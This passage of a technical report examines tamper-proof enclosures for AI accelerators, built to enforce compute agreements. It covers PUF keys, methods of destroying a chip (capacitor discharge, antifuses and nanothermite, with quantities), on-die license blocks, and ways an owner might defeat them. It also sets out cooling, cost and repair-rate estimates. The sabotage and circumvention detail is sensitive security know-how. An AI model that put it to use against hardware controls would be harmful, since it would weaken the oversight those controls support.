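According to Petrie and Aarne, rebuilding a key from a PUF may take seconds, while active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds. The time available to respond depends on the tool's speed and the distance it has to travel. The outer surface of Immler's 2019 electrode cover is 7.4 millimeters above the circuit board. A drill advancing 1 millimeter a second would take over seven seconds to cross that gap, so even a slow check might finish in time. A tool moving at 1 meter a second would cross it in about 7 milliseconds. The cover takes 38 milliseconds to complete one full set of readings, so it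 would be too slow, but Thales' mesh sensor, which reacts in less than a tenth of a millisecond, would be fast enough.

A battery-free PUF protects the key while the power is off, but an enclosure without power can't damage the chip. An owner could open the enclosure while the power was off and disconnect whatever was meant to destroy the accelerator before turning it back on. Physical destruction therefore requires sensors that never turn off and a battery or other stored energy, even if the key comes from a battery-free enclosure.

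### Destroying the accelerator

A destroyed chip is useless even to an owner who has all the firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy a chip, but they don't report that anyone has built any of the three into an AI accelerator.

Large capacitors store charge while the accelerator is running. When the sensors detect tampering, the capacitors discharge into the chip at a voltage its circuits can't withstand. This method suits retrofitting because it adds parts around the chip without changing the chip itself.

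Columbia University's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* describes a small self-destruct circuit, built into a chip, that applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than 1 volt. The current pushes metal atoms out of place until wires break, and the voltage breaks down the insulation inside the transistors. This destroys only the circuits that generate a key from the chip's physical fingerprint (a PUF key), so an accelerator with this feature could still compute.

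Destroying a whole accelerator would be harder. A chip that uses 1,200 watts at about 1 volt draws over 1,000 amps, and its power supply is built to keep the voltage steady. The capacitors would have to overcome that supply, and they might ruin some parts of the chip while leaving others usable. They slowly lose their charge once the power is off, so a chip in storage would need a battery to keep them charged. They could also shock a technician, and an accidental discharge could damage neighboring parts.

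An antifuse is a tiny gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently turns into a connection. Chips already use antifuses to store data that nobody should be able to change back. The proposal is to spread thousands or millions of them through an accelerator that works only if they are in the right pattern. The tamper response would connect large numbers of them, and an owner would have to find and undo each one to restore the chip.

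Manufacturers would have to build antifuses deep into a new chip design, because they can't add them to finished chips. The components are mature, but using them to disable a whole accelerator has only been proposed. They seem the safest of the three because they don't involve fire or flying fragments. Their weak point is the source of the high voltage. Petrie (2025) warns in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an attacker may be able to disable an external source, which would leave the antifuses unchanged.

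Nanothermite is a reactive mixture of very fine particles that releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* (Sevely, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an add-on module that destroys a memory chip within a few milliseconds of detecting an intrusion. The module needs no special chip design, so it could in principle be retrofitted. A later conference poster by Rossi, Sevely and colleagues reports that 400 milligrams of their mixture destroyed a piece of silicon of about 120 cubic millimeters in less than 10 milliseconds.

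A large accelerator die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) might measure 800 square millimeters and be three quarters of a millimeter thick, giving it five times that volume. If the amount of nanothermite needed scales with volume, each die would need 2 grams, and 100,000 accelerators would need 200 kilograms. Safety rules at LAAS, the French laboratory behind this work, forbid making more than 10 milligrams of nanothermite at a time or storing it dry. Those rules are for loose powder, and a printed layer may be less sensitive. Even so, a data center would have to keep the material beside hot chips for years, and shippers and insurers would probably object. Of the three methods, this one has the best published evidence that it destroys silicon, but it also poses the greatest risk to people.

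With any of these methods, a false alarm destroys the owner's accelerator, whereas a chip that has only lost its key could go back for inspection and re-enrolment. Petrie and Aarne suggest several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an intruder can't prevent it by disabling one. But if the response destroys the chip, each added sensor increases the risk of losing it to a false alarm.

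An enemy who could trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy an entire data center. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would therefore keep the response mechanism completely separate from the trusted processor, which receives messages and software updates from outside.

Testing whether a chip destroys itself correctly leaves it unsellable, so a manufacturer can't test every device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory secretly made 1,000 devices with a faulty response, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The sample also has to be large enough to measure reliability. Even if 100 devices in a row destroyed themselves correctly, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high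 as 3 percent.

### Putting the control circuits on the accelerator die

If the circuits that enforce the rules are part of the accelerator die, the owner can't just open the enclosure and unplug them. Petrie's proposal takes this furthest, with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the die. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as some of the addition or the routing of data. Whenever the chip is turned on, each block starts with an allowance of zero and produces a random number. An outside authority signs that number to create a license, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

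The blocks contain only the authority's public key, so an intruder who reads everything on the chip learns no secret. The blocks also don't need to detect tampering. Petrie estimates that each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

An owner with a focused ion beam might be able to disable a block, but would have to do this thousands of times on each chip. Suppose disabling half of the 10,000 blocks were enough, and each took an hour. One chip would then occupy a machine for about seven months. If each change had a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the chip, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive all 5,000 changes. Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and this method would be impractical at that scale.

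Having thousands of blocks doesn't help if someone steals the authority's signing key, finds a mistake in the blocks' shared design, or finds a path through the chip that the blocks don't control. Petrie recommends mixing several designs with different cryptography, dividing control of the signing key among several parties, and examining samples of finished chips. A faulty block might also stop an honest owner's legitimate work.

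Ansari compares this approach with a single trusted processor in an enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy but are physically exposed all over the chip. A single processor is easier to protect, but everything depends on it. Aarne and Petrie point out that engineers can check a circuit's logic by mathematical proof much more easily than they can check a physical barrier. This favors relying more on logic and less on the enclosure for protection.

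*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a commercial case against using an AI chip to check itself. Improving the security might mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which its maker has strong reasons to avoid. Separate checking hardware could be developed on its own schedule. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new circuits to all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced work. An enclosure could, in principle, go around existing chips.

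Whether an accelerator with built-in controls still needs an envelope depends on what the agreement requires. The blocks might be enough on their own to stop large-scale unlicensed use. But if the agreement requires trustworthy reports of what the chip has done, something on the chip must hold a private signing key, which an intruder could copy. Petrie suggests that future blocks could sign records of the work they allow, but they would then contain secrets that need protection. The blocks also don't hide a model's weights as they travel between the die and its memory. An enclosure would also help protect the blocks. Petrie lists it among the defenses against physical changes to their circuits, and Petrie and Aarne think a larger enclosure may still be important to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

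Without an envelope, an authority that issues licenses also can't be sure which chip a request comes from. The blocks' random numbers are unsigned, so an owner could pass off requests from an opened chip as coming from an intact one. The authority could limit the damage by giving each registered chip a fixed number of licenses and ending the supply if that chip's "all OK" signal stopped. The owner could then run an opened chip only by leaving an intact one idle.

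## Heat, cooling and cables around an AI accelerator

HSMs run cool. A card powered only by a standard PCI Express slot can draw at most 75 watts, and the older kind of slot that held the IBM 4758 supplied at most 25. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200 accelerator, 16 times the PCI Express slot's limit.

Newer accelerators produce even more heat. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia's Rubin chip draws up to 2,300 watts at its fastest setting and 1,800 at the setting Nvidia considers most efficient. Nvidia lists the rack that holds 72 of these chips as in full production. AMD's competing MI455X draws over 2,000 watts, according to AlgeriaTech.

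Chu and colleagues put a Rubin rack at 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 for the previous generation, Blackwell. Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. A 220-kilowatt rack gives off as much heat as nearly 3,000 75-watt HSM cards. In its guide *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, the server maker 2CRSi expects 600-kilowatt racks in 2027.

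### Heat through a thin layer

Large processors sit face down, so most of their heat leaves through the back of the silicon, the side that the Philips coating left open. A mesh that protected the back directly would lie between the silicon and the cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. All of that heat would have to pass through the mesh. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

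ΔT = P · t / (k · A),

where P is the power, t is the thickness of the layer, k is how well the material conducts heat, and A is the area.

An HSM can tolerate thick potting. If a card gives off 25 watts through 5 millimeters of epoxy with k = 0.2 watts per meter per degree, over an area of 200 square centimeters, the inside is about 31 °C hotter than the outside. An accelerator gives off far more heat over a far smaller area. The table assumes a layer only 0.1 millimeters thick over 16 square centimeters, roughly the area of the two large pieces of silicon in a B200 or Rubin.

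| Material of the layer | k | Difference at 1,200 W | Difference at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plastic | 0.2 | 375 °C | 719 °C |
| Plastic filled with heat-conducting particles | 3 | 25 °C | 48 °C |
| Ceramic such as aluminum nitride | 170 | 0.4 °C | 0.8 °C |

Nvidia rates its Rubin racks for coolant that enters at 45 °C. If the silicon has to stay below 95 °C, the temperature can rise by at most 50 degrees between the liquid and the transistors, including the rise across the cold plate. This limit rules out plain plastic. The filled plastic would use half of the 50 degrees at 1,200 watts and nearly all of them at 2,300 watts.

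Even thinner plastic would make the chip too hot. Immler's electrode cover has 12 micrometers of plastic between its two layers of electrodes, and that film alone would make the chip 45 degrees hotter at 1,200 watts and 86 degrees hotter at 2,300. The Philips coating would add less heat because it is only 6 micrometers thick and consists of minerals. If it conducts heat about as well as glass, with a thermal conductivity of 1 W/m·K, it would add 9 degrees at 2,300 watts. The chip might therefore stay cool enough with a coating on its back, but the Philips sensors were in the metal layers on the front. A manufacturer would have to build new sensors on the back and connect them through the silicon.

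The formula assumes that heat spreads evenly over the chip, but a spot that produces twice the average heat per square millimeter would have about twice the temperature difference. It also assumes perfect contact, but every added layer needs another joint. A joint of ordinary thermal paste 0.05 millimeters thick, with k = 4, would add 18 degrees at 2,300 watts, far more than the ceramic itself.

Rubin chips, however, have a metal lid that spreads the heat before it reaches the cold plate. If the lid tripled the area the heat passes through, a filled plastic layer on top would add 16 degrees instead of 48. According to Chu and colleagues, most operators of Blackwell systems still design for water at 20 to 30 °C. Many of them could therefore offset the 16 degrees by supplying colder water than the chip needs.

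A plastic mesh therefore can't go under the cold plate. A filled plastic mesh might go above the lid, and a ceramic mesh could go in either place if its joints were good enough. The ceramic mesh would also need insulation, because Nvidia fills the gap between the lid and the cold plate with liquid metal, which would short any bare conductors. The liquid metal is so corrosive to copper that Nvidia plates the surfaces on both sides with gold.

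### Letting the coolant carry the heat out

If the mesh wraps around both the chip and its cold plate, coolant can carry the heat out through a pair of tubes. The heat then doesn't have to pass through the mesh, so the mesh can be ordinary plastic.

2CRSi estimates that liquid cooling removes about 98 percent of a Rubin rack's heat. A tray (a flat drawer that slides into the rack) with four accelerators produces about 10 kilowatts, so some 200 watts would have to leave in other ways. If all of that heat passed through a plastic film 0.3 millimeters thick covering 0.7 square meters of the tray's surface, the film would raise the tray's temperature by less than half a degree.

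Liquid also needs much smaller openings than air. Air moving at 5 meters a second needs an opening of about 100 square centimeters to remove 1,200 watts while warming by 20 degrees. Water moving at 2 meters a second can do the same through a tube 3 millimeters wide. Nvidia doesn't offer an air-cooled Rubin, and Rubin trays have no fans, while fans still removed about 15 percent of the heat from Blackwell trays. In this respect, the hottest accelerators may be easier to enclose than their predecessors.

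Many accelerators still depend on fans. For these, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which has no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors inside the enclosure would measure the shape of the foam, so cutting a channel through it would change the fingerprint. This is only a suggestion, and dust could be a problem because it would block the foam and might also alter its radio response.

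A coolant tube is also a hole, and even a 3-millimeter tube is ten times as wide as the holes that Immler's cover was designed to detect. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a barrier in the tube that lets liquid through but blocks tools. The cold plate over a Rubin chip already partly serves as such a barrier, because its channels are only 0.1 millimeters apart from center to center. An intruder who came in through the tube would have to cut through copper to reach the chip, and a moisture sensor might detect the leaking coolant.

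A safer but more complicated design circulates coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure. The coolant passes its heat through a solid metal wall to a second loop outside, so no tube leads from outside to the chips. The design needs a pump inside the sealed space, where a technician can't easily replace it. The outside water must also be colder, because the heat exchanger needs a temperature difference to work. If it needed a difference of 5 degrees, the water would have to arrive at 40 °C instead of 45 °C.

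Data centers already use this arrangement on a larger scale. A coolant distribution unit separates the liquid that runs through the racks from the building's water, and one unit typically serves about ten racks. Supermicro offers units that fit inside a single rack. An enclosure around the whole rack could contain such a unit, so only the building's water would cross the boundary.

### Choosing what to enclose

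Petrie and Aarne compare boundaries around anything from one chip to an entire data center. The table applies their comparison to Nvidia's Rubin rack. The tube widths are calculated on the assumption that the water warms by 20 degrees and flows at 2 meters a second.

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | How heat leaves | Connections that cross it | Coolant openings | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
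| Chip | 1 | 1.8–2.3 kW through the mesh | Thousands of solder joints | None | Replace the chip or its board |
| Board | 2 | 4.8 kW in coolant | About 140 backplane cables, power, links to the front of the tray | Two, 6 mm wide | Replace the board |
| Tray | 4 | About 10 kW in coolant | About 280 backplane cables, 8 optical ports, power, management | Two, 9 mm wide | Replace the tray |
| Rack | 72 | 180–220 kW in coolant | About 144 optical ports, 8 power feeds, management | Two, 4 cm wide | Open the enclosure |
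| Room | Hundreds or thousands | Building's cooling system | Building's power and network | Building's pipes | Work inside as usual |

A boundary around the chip exposes the least, and manufacturers could add it early in production. But it has the worst heat problem, and the electrical connections are almost as difficult. Power reaches the silicon at about 1 volt, so a 2,300-watt chip needs about 2,300 amps, and all the copper carrying this current must cross the boundary.

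A boundary around the board looks more practical. Each of Nvidia's boards holds two Rubin chips and an ordinary processor, and draws 4,800 watts at 50 volts, or 96 amps. A single cold plate covers the whole board, and the factory attaches it as soon as the board is complete. A manufacturer could fit a mesh at that stage. The board's memory modules sit in sockets, so technicians can replace a faulty one on its own, but sealing the board would prevent this.

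Technicians already remove the tray when something breaks, so a sealed tray would fit existing practice. The sealed tray would also enclose some circuits that the owner designed. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia lets customers substitute their own modules for power delivery, management and the tray's outside network connection, and large cloud companies often do. An inspector would have to examine these modules before the tray was sealed. The slot for the management module might suit the inspector's trusted processor, because Petrie and Aarne list that kind of module among the components they would adapt.

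Getting cables out of an enclosed board or tray is hard. The IBM 4758 had one thin, flat cable, which could be led out between folds of mesh. A Rubin rack links its accelerators with about 5,000 copper cables in its backplane, or about 70 per accelerator. These links send signals in both directions at once over the same pair of wires and tolerate very little signal loss, so a long folded exit path could make them unreliable. The enclosure would probably need a short, dense connector surrounded by sensors.

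An enclosure around the rack keeps the backplane inside. Most data leaving the rack travels through optical fiber, which can follow a long, gently curving path with almost no loss. AMD describes the rack, rather than the chip or server, as the basic unit of AI computing. But with a rack-sized enclosure, one breach would expose 72 accelerators, and any repair would require opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grids, where a dead chip interrupts routes between its neighbors.

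Encryption weakens the case for enclosing the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that Rubin racks encrypt all the links among their 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. If this works as intended, someone who taps a backplane cable learns little, so each tray can have its own enclosure. The encryption keys would still need protection inside the tray.

Several racks can also share an enclosure. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a sheet-metal room around eight Blackwell racks (576 accelerators), mainly to stop the owner from secretly sending data in or out by radio, sound or hidden cables. Air, cables and coolant pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. The coolant falls through air into a transparent tank, so that nobody can hide a cable in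 the pipe and sound can't travel along the water. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor.

The eight-rack room has maintenance doors and no mesh in its walls, and it relies on guards, cameras and surprise inspections, so it is closer to a guarded building than to a hardware security module (HSM). MIRI based the design on three weeks of research and expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype first.

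For liquid-cooled accelerators, a board or tray seems the best unit to enclose first. Enclosing at this level keeps the mesh out of the path of the heat, limits a breach to a few chips, and lets technicians replace the whole unit. Nvidia also plans to publish its tray and rack designs as an open standard, which would let an independent company make enclosures that fit equipment from many suppliers.

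### Fingerprints in a working rack

An enclosure's fingerprint has to stay recognizable while the accelerators inside heat up, cool down and vibrate. No published test seems to have measured this around a liquid-cooled accelerator, so the best available evidence comes from sensors in milder conditions.

The power draw of an AI rack changes abruptly because thousands of chips start and stop work together. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes energy storage in the rack that smooths these changes and cuts peak power during training by 13 percent. The storage helps the electricity grid but does little for a mesh, because the mesh's temperature still depends on whether the rack is busy or idle.

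The coolant may enter a rack at 45 °C and leave at 65 °C. If a copper mesh warmed by 20 °C between idle and full load, its resistance would rise by about 8 percent, far more than a small hole would add. The mesh would also be cooler near the incoming coolant than near the outgoing coolant, so the usual temperature corrections would leave errors.

An envelope that supplies the key would face the same temperatures, which are well above the range of the published wiretap code. One remedy would be to enrol the envelope at 45 °C and circulate coolant at that temperature for a few minutes before each start. The device would then derive its key at nearly the same temperature every time, before the accelerators began to heat it. The continuous monitoring that follows would still need wider limits.

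Pumps and vibration should disturb radio sensing more than Immler's cover. The cover's electrodes are micrometers apart in a solid film between two copper shields, so a nearby pump should hardly affect them. Water reflects and absorbs radio waves, so a vibrating tube or a stream of bubbles could look like a moving object to a radio sensor. Removing the fans helps, since they were a major disturbance in the radio tests on ordinary computers.

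Connectors are another weak point. If vibration interrupts the contact between a mesh and its monitor for a millisecond, the monitor registers what appears to be a cut conductor. It could be set to delay its response in case the contact returns, but the delay must be short if the enclosure has to respond within milliseconds. Soldering the connection would be more reliable but would make the enclosure harder to repair.

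Aging comes partly from repeated heating. An aluminum case half a meter long grows by about 0.2 millimeters when it warms by 20 degrees, stretching any mesh glued to it. One such cycle a day would stretch the mesh about 1,800 times in five years. A manufacturer could put each enclosure through many heating cycles before enrolment, as Moeskops and colleagues recommend for their glitter, but this would not prevent slow damage later.

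A monitor might also be trained to recognize normal operation. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype for battlefield devices that recognizes two kinds of normal surroundings and four kinds of physical attack. It responds in stages to reduce false alarms. An AI rack has many more normal states, and its owner chooses most of them. An owner could therefore run unusual workloads for months to train the monitor to accept strange readings before tampering. The researchers studied deliberate attacks on the learning process and developed a countermeasure, but an attacker in a data center would have much more control over the training data.

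### Enclosures that exist and enclosures on paper

No company appears to sell a current AI accelerator in an enclosure comparable to the 4758's. Petrie and Aarne name IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, as the sellers of devices certified at the highest level of FIPS 140. They think the techniques could work for accelerators if someone adapted them to their shape and heat.

TamperSec, a start-up, is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware, with layers of sensors and conductive traces. It does not seem to have published test results. A project listed in the PL Network directory is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that could enforce rules on its own use. The project says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but the listing contains no measurements. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how well either effort's hardware resists intrusion.

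Experiments on actual accelerators have focused more on responding to tampering than on detecting it. A 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported trials of physically destroying an older Nvidia P100. The results were mixed, and substantial safety and permit hurdles remained. The trials did not include an enclosure that could detect tampering and trigger the destruction.

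The anti-tamper radio is probably the closest tested sensor to a full enclosure for AI hardware, but the ordinary server it protected uses a small fraction of a Rubin tray's power and has no coolant tubes. There is better evidence that the electrode covers detect small holes, but nobody has published a test of one around an accelerator.

Demand may come first from AI companies that want to protect their own models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for protecting models against the most capable states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

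The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles confidential data without encryption. This includes its computing circuits and memory, because data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it, so protecting only the small circuit that holds the keys would not be enough. They leave the choice of mechanism open but mention zeroization as one possible response to tampering. They also require inspections before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

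Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers do not claim their existing protections for data on commercial accelerators can withstand physical attacks. They tell buyers to approach chipmakers while a new chip is still being designed, because its security features take years to develop. An external enclosure could be ready sooner, but it would not provide the memory protection and encrypted links that the draft also requires.

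The same draft requires radio-shielded racks for the most sensitive systems. The shielding must reduce signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. MIRI says some existing enclosures achieve this over part of the range, but that an AI rack's airflow, power cables and optical links make it difficult. Liquid cooling removes much of the airflow problem. A shielded rack would still need a mesh or another sensor to detect drilling.

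RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes security measures for a whole building. The data centers would run trained models for uses such as national security, with one-way data links and strict limits on who can enter. RAND considers the necessary technologies proven and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

Both the SL5 draft and RAND's plan are for owners who want the protection to work, as a bank does with an HSM. An international agreement could reuse the meshes and sensors that these buyers pay for, but someone other than the owner would have to control enrolment and repair.

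## What sealed accelerators would cost to build and maintain

No company seems to sell a sealed AI accelerator, so there is no price to look up. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Hardware prices have risen so fast that 5 percent now comes to thousands of dollars per accelerator.

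| Nvidia hardware | Price | Price per accelerator | 5 percent of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server with 8 accelerators, 2025 | $190,000 | $24,000 | $1,200 |
| GB200 rack with 72, 2025 | $3.1 million | $43,000 | $2,200 |
| GB300 rack with 72, 2026 | $4–5 million | $56,000–69,000 | $2,800–3,500 |
| Rubin rack with 72, 2026 | $7.8–9.1 million | $108,000–126,000 | $5,400–6,300 |

The price per accelerator includes its share of the processors, switches and cooling around it. The 2025 prices come from *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, which also gives the lower GB300 price. The higher GB300 price comes from Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on recent purchase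 orders. Another bank, Bernstein, expects higher memory prices to raise the cost of a Rubin rack to $9.1 million, as Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. These prices may change again soon because rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

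### Materials, design and lost performance

HSMs would be the natural comparison, but their prices are often not public. The reseller CDW, for example, asks buyers of the *Entrust nShield Solo XC F2 Hardware Security Module* to request a quote. Even a quoted price would reveal little about the cost of the mesh, because that price also covers a small computer, its software, its certification and the seller's profit.

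The parts that sense an intrusion can be cheap. Götte and Scheuermann's mesh monitor costs 10 euros, not counting the mesh, battery, assembly and testing. Their mesh was small, though, and a Rubin tray has about 0.7 square meters of surface, roughly 36 times the area of Immler's electrode cover. Even if a tray needed 36 monitors, they would cost 360 euros, or about 0.1 percent of the tray's $430,000 price. A part that destroys the chip could also be cheap, at about $9 before permits and certified containment, according to the BSides Las Vegas talk.

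The cost of the envelope itself is the main unknown. Götte and Scheuermann call specially made meshes expensive, but there seem to be no published prices for the electrode covers, the wrapped envelope or IBM's mesh. Any such price would be hard to apply to a tray, because a larger sheet is more likely to contain a defect and has to fit around coolant tubes and hundreds of cables.

No published figure exists for design and certification either. If they cost $100 million, which is only an assumption, they would add $1,000 to each of 100,000 accelerators or $100 to each of a million. Part of the work would have to be repeated for every new tray design. Delay also matters, because large cloud companies expect their servers to last five or six years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. An enclosure that arrived 18 months after the chip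 would miss at least a quarter of the chip's working life.

Lost performance could cost more than the parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of its computing power, which is above their 1 to 2 percent guess for ordinary circumstances. Encrypting all the traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 percent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company, so these losses would come to about $490 a year for the links and $1,800 for the memory. An enclosure around the board or tray avoids the memory loss because the memory is inside. Rubin racks already encrypt their internal links, so the link loss may not be an extra cost. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a trusted processor.

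No one has published a figure for the cost of lost rack space, but it could be high. A Rubin rack holds 18 trays of four accelerators each. If sealed trays were thicker and only 17 fit, the owner would lose 5.6 percent of the rack's computing power, which is more than the entire 5 percent allowance.

### How often a sealed box would need repair

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. That is 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a sealed box of 8 GPUs running all year would have about 1.4 interruptions, and a box of 72 would have about 12. If each interruption required opening the box, the larger one would be opened about once a month.

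Many interruptions don't require a new part. Software bugs caused 54 of the 419 interruptions, though Meta attributes about 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three required significant manual intervention, but more machines may have needed repair, because automation can move a job to a healthy server and leave the faulty one for a technician.

Hardware may also remain usable after a fault. When a GPU finds a memory error it can't correct, it can stop using the affected part and carry on with the rest of the memory. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs, according to figures cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). Some of the remaining failures would need only a reset, so even the corrected rates in the table below may be too high.

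Newer data from Meta show a lower interruption rate on one cluster and a higher one on another. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had been the top cause but fell to 7.4 percent of interruptions after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated misbehaving GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU. A job of that size spans several buildings, so it may have more network faults, which could be fixed without opening a sealed box.

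The figure closest to a true repair rate comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The table assumes that this rate is per server, and that IBM's and Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each.

| Basis of the estimate | Events a year, box of 8 | Events a year, box of 72 |
|---|---|---|
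| Llama 3, all interruptions | 1.4 | 12 |
| Llama 3, if restarting fixes 22.7% | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3, if restarting fixes 73% | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all interruptions | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| The same job, hardware only | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Meta's 100,000-GPU job, all failures | 2.3 | 21 |
| IBM's hardware failures | 0.2–0.6 | 2.2–5.4 |

A reasonable working figure is 0.4 repairs a year for eight accelerators, or 0.05 each. This is near the middle of IBM's range and agrees with the larger correction to the Llama 3 data. If ByteDance's experience is more typical, the true rate could be more than twice as high. Newer chips could also be less reliable. One study that Kim and colleagues cite found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on the older A100s, perhaps because H100s have more memory.

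A few machines can cause repeated interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. A manufacturer would like to find such machines before sealing them, but *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of cluster failures, reports that operators can't identify them in advance. Operators can find some of these machines by running them. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose operators cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring faults.

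A manufacturer could therefore run each tray for several weeks under guard before sealing it. Four weeks of this testing would use 1.5 percent of a five-year life, worth about $1,700 per Rubin accelerator. Operators already do some of this testing, so the extra cost might be lower.

### Spares, smaller boxes and supervised openings

At 0.05 repairs per accelerator per year, 100,000 accelerators would need about 5,000 repairs a year, however many are sealed in each box. With more accelerators in a box, each repair would interrupt more working ones.

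One remedy is to put spare accelerators in the box and never open it. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Nvidia already recommends running 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs and keeping eight as spares or for less urgent work. A technician can replace a failed tray while the rack is running, which restores the spares, but a sealed rack would have only the original eight. At the working rate, it would lose about 16 accelerators in five years, and the chance that 64 still worked at the end would be only 1 or 2 percent. If just 1 percent of accelerators failed permanently each year, the chance would be about 99 percent. The case for a rack that stays sealed therefore depends on how often accelerators fail beyond remote recovery, a rate that nobody seems to have published.

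Spare accelerators also can't replace a broken pump, switch or cable. Patel and Nishball found that the copper backplane of the GB200 rack was still unreliable after long testing. Semiconductor Engineering reports that repairs to these racks take about ten times as long as repairs to the previous generation. Sealing the individual trays instead of the whole rack would leave the backplane accessible.

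With smaller boxes, a technician can replace the whole unit and restart the rack. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes keeping four spare servers for such swaps, alongside the 60 used in training. But if the owner scrapped every faulty tray, each repair would waste up to three good accelerators. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin chip costs $55,000, so 5,000 such repairs a year would waste up to $825 million.

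It would be much cheaper to open the tray under supervision, replace the faulty part, fit a new envelope and enrol it. If this took two weeks, about 190 of the 25,000 trays would be out of service at any time, so the owner would need about 0.8 percent more hardware. If each repair took two inspectors a day, the repairs would require 10,000 working days a year, enough to occupy about 45 people. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that is $10 million a year. Routine inspection would take far less time. Checking 300 randomly chosen devices four times a year, at an hour each, would take about 150 working days. No published figure seems to exist for either kind of inspection.

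Supervised opening works less well for a sealed rack, because each repair would idle all 72 accelerators. At the assumed repair rate, a rack would need 3.6 repairs a year. Even if each took only three days, the whole rack would be idle for about 11 days a year, or 3 percent of the time.

Designers can also avoid opening the enclosure for some repairs by leaving unreliable parts outside it. Storage drives caused 30 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newer job, and opening a $430,000 tray to replace a drive would be wasteful. The drives could stay outside if the tray encrypted everything it wrote to them.

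### The yearly cost of false alarms

Suppose each false alarm destroys one $55,000 chip. The last column shows the cost if the owner also loses the chip's share of the surrounding hardware.

| Alarms per accelerator per year | Chips lost out of 100,000 | Cost of the chips | Cost with surrounding hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | $550,000 | $1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | $5.5 million | $11 million |
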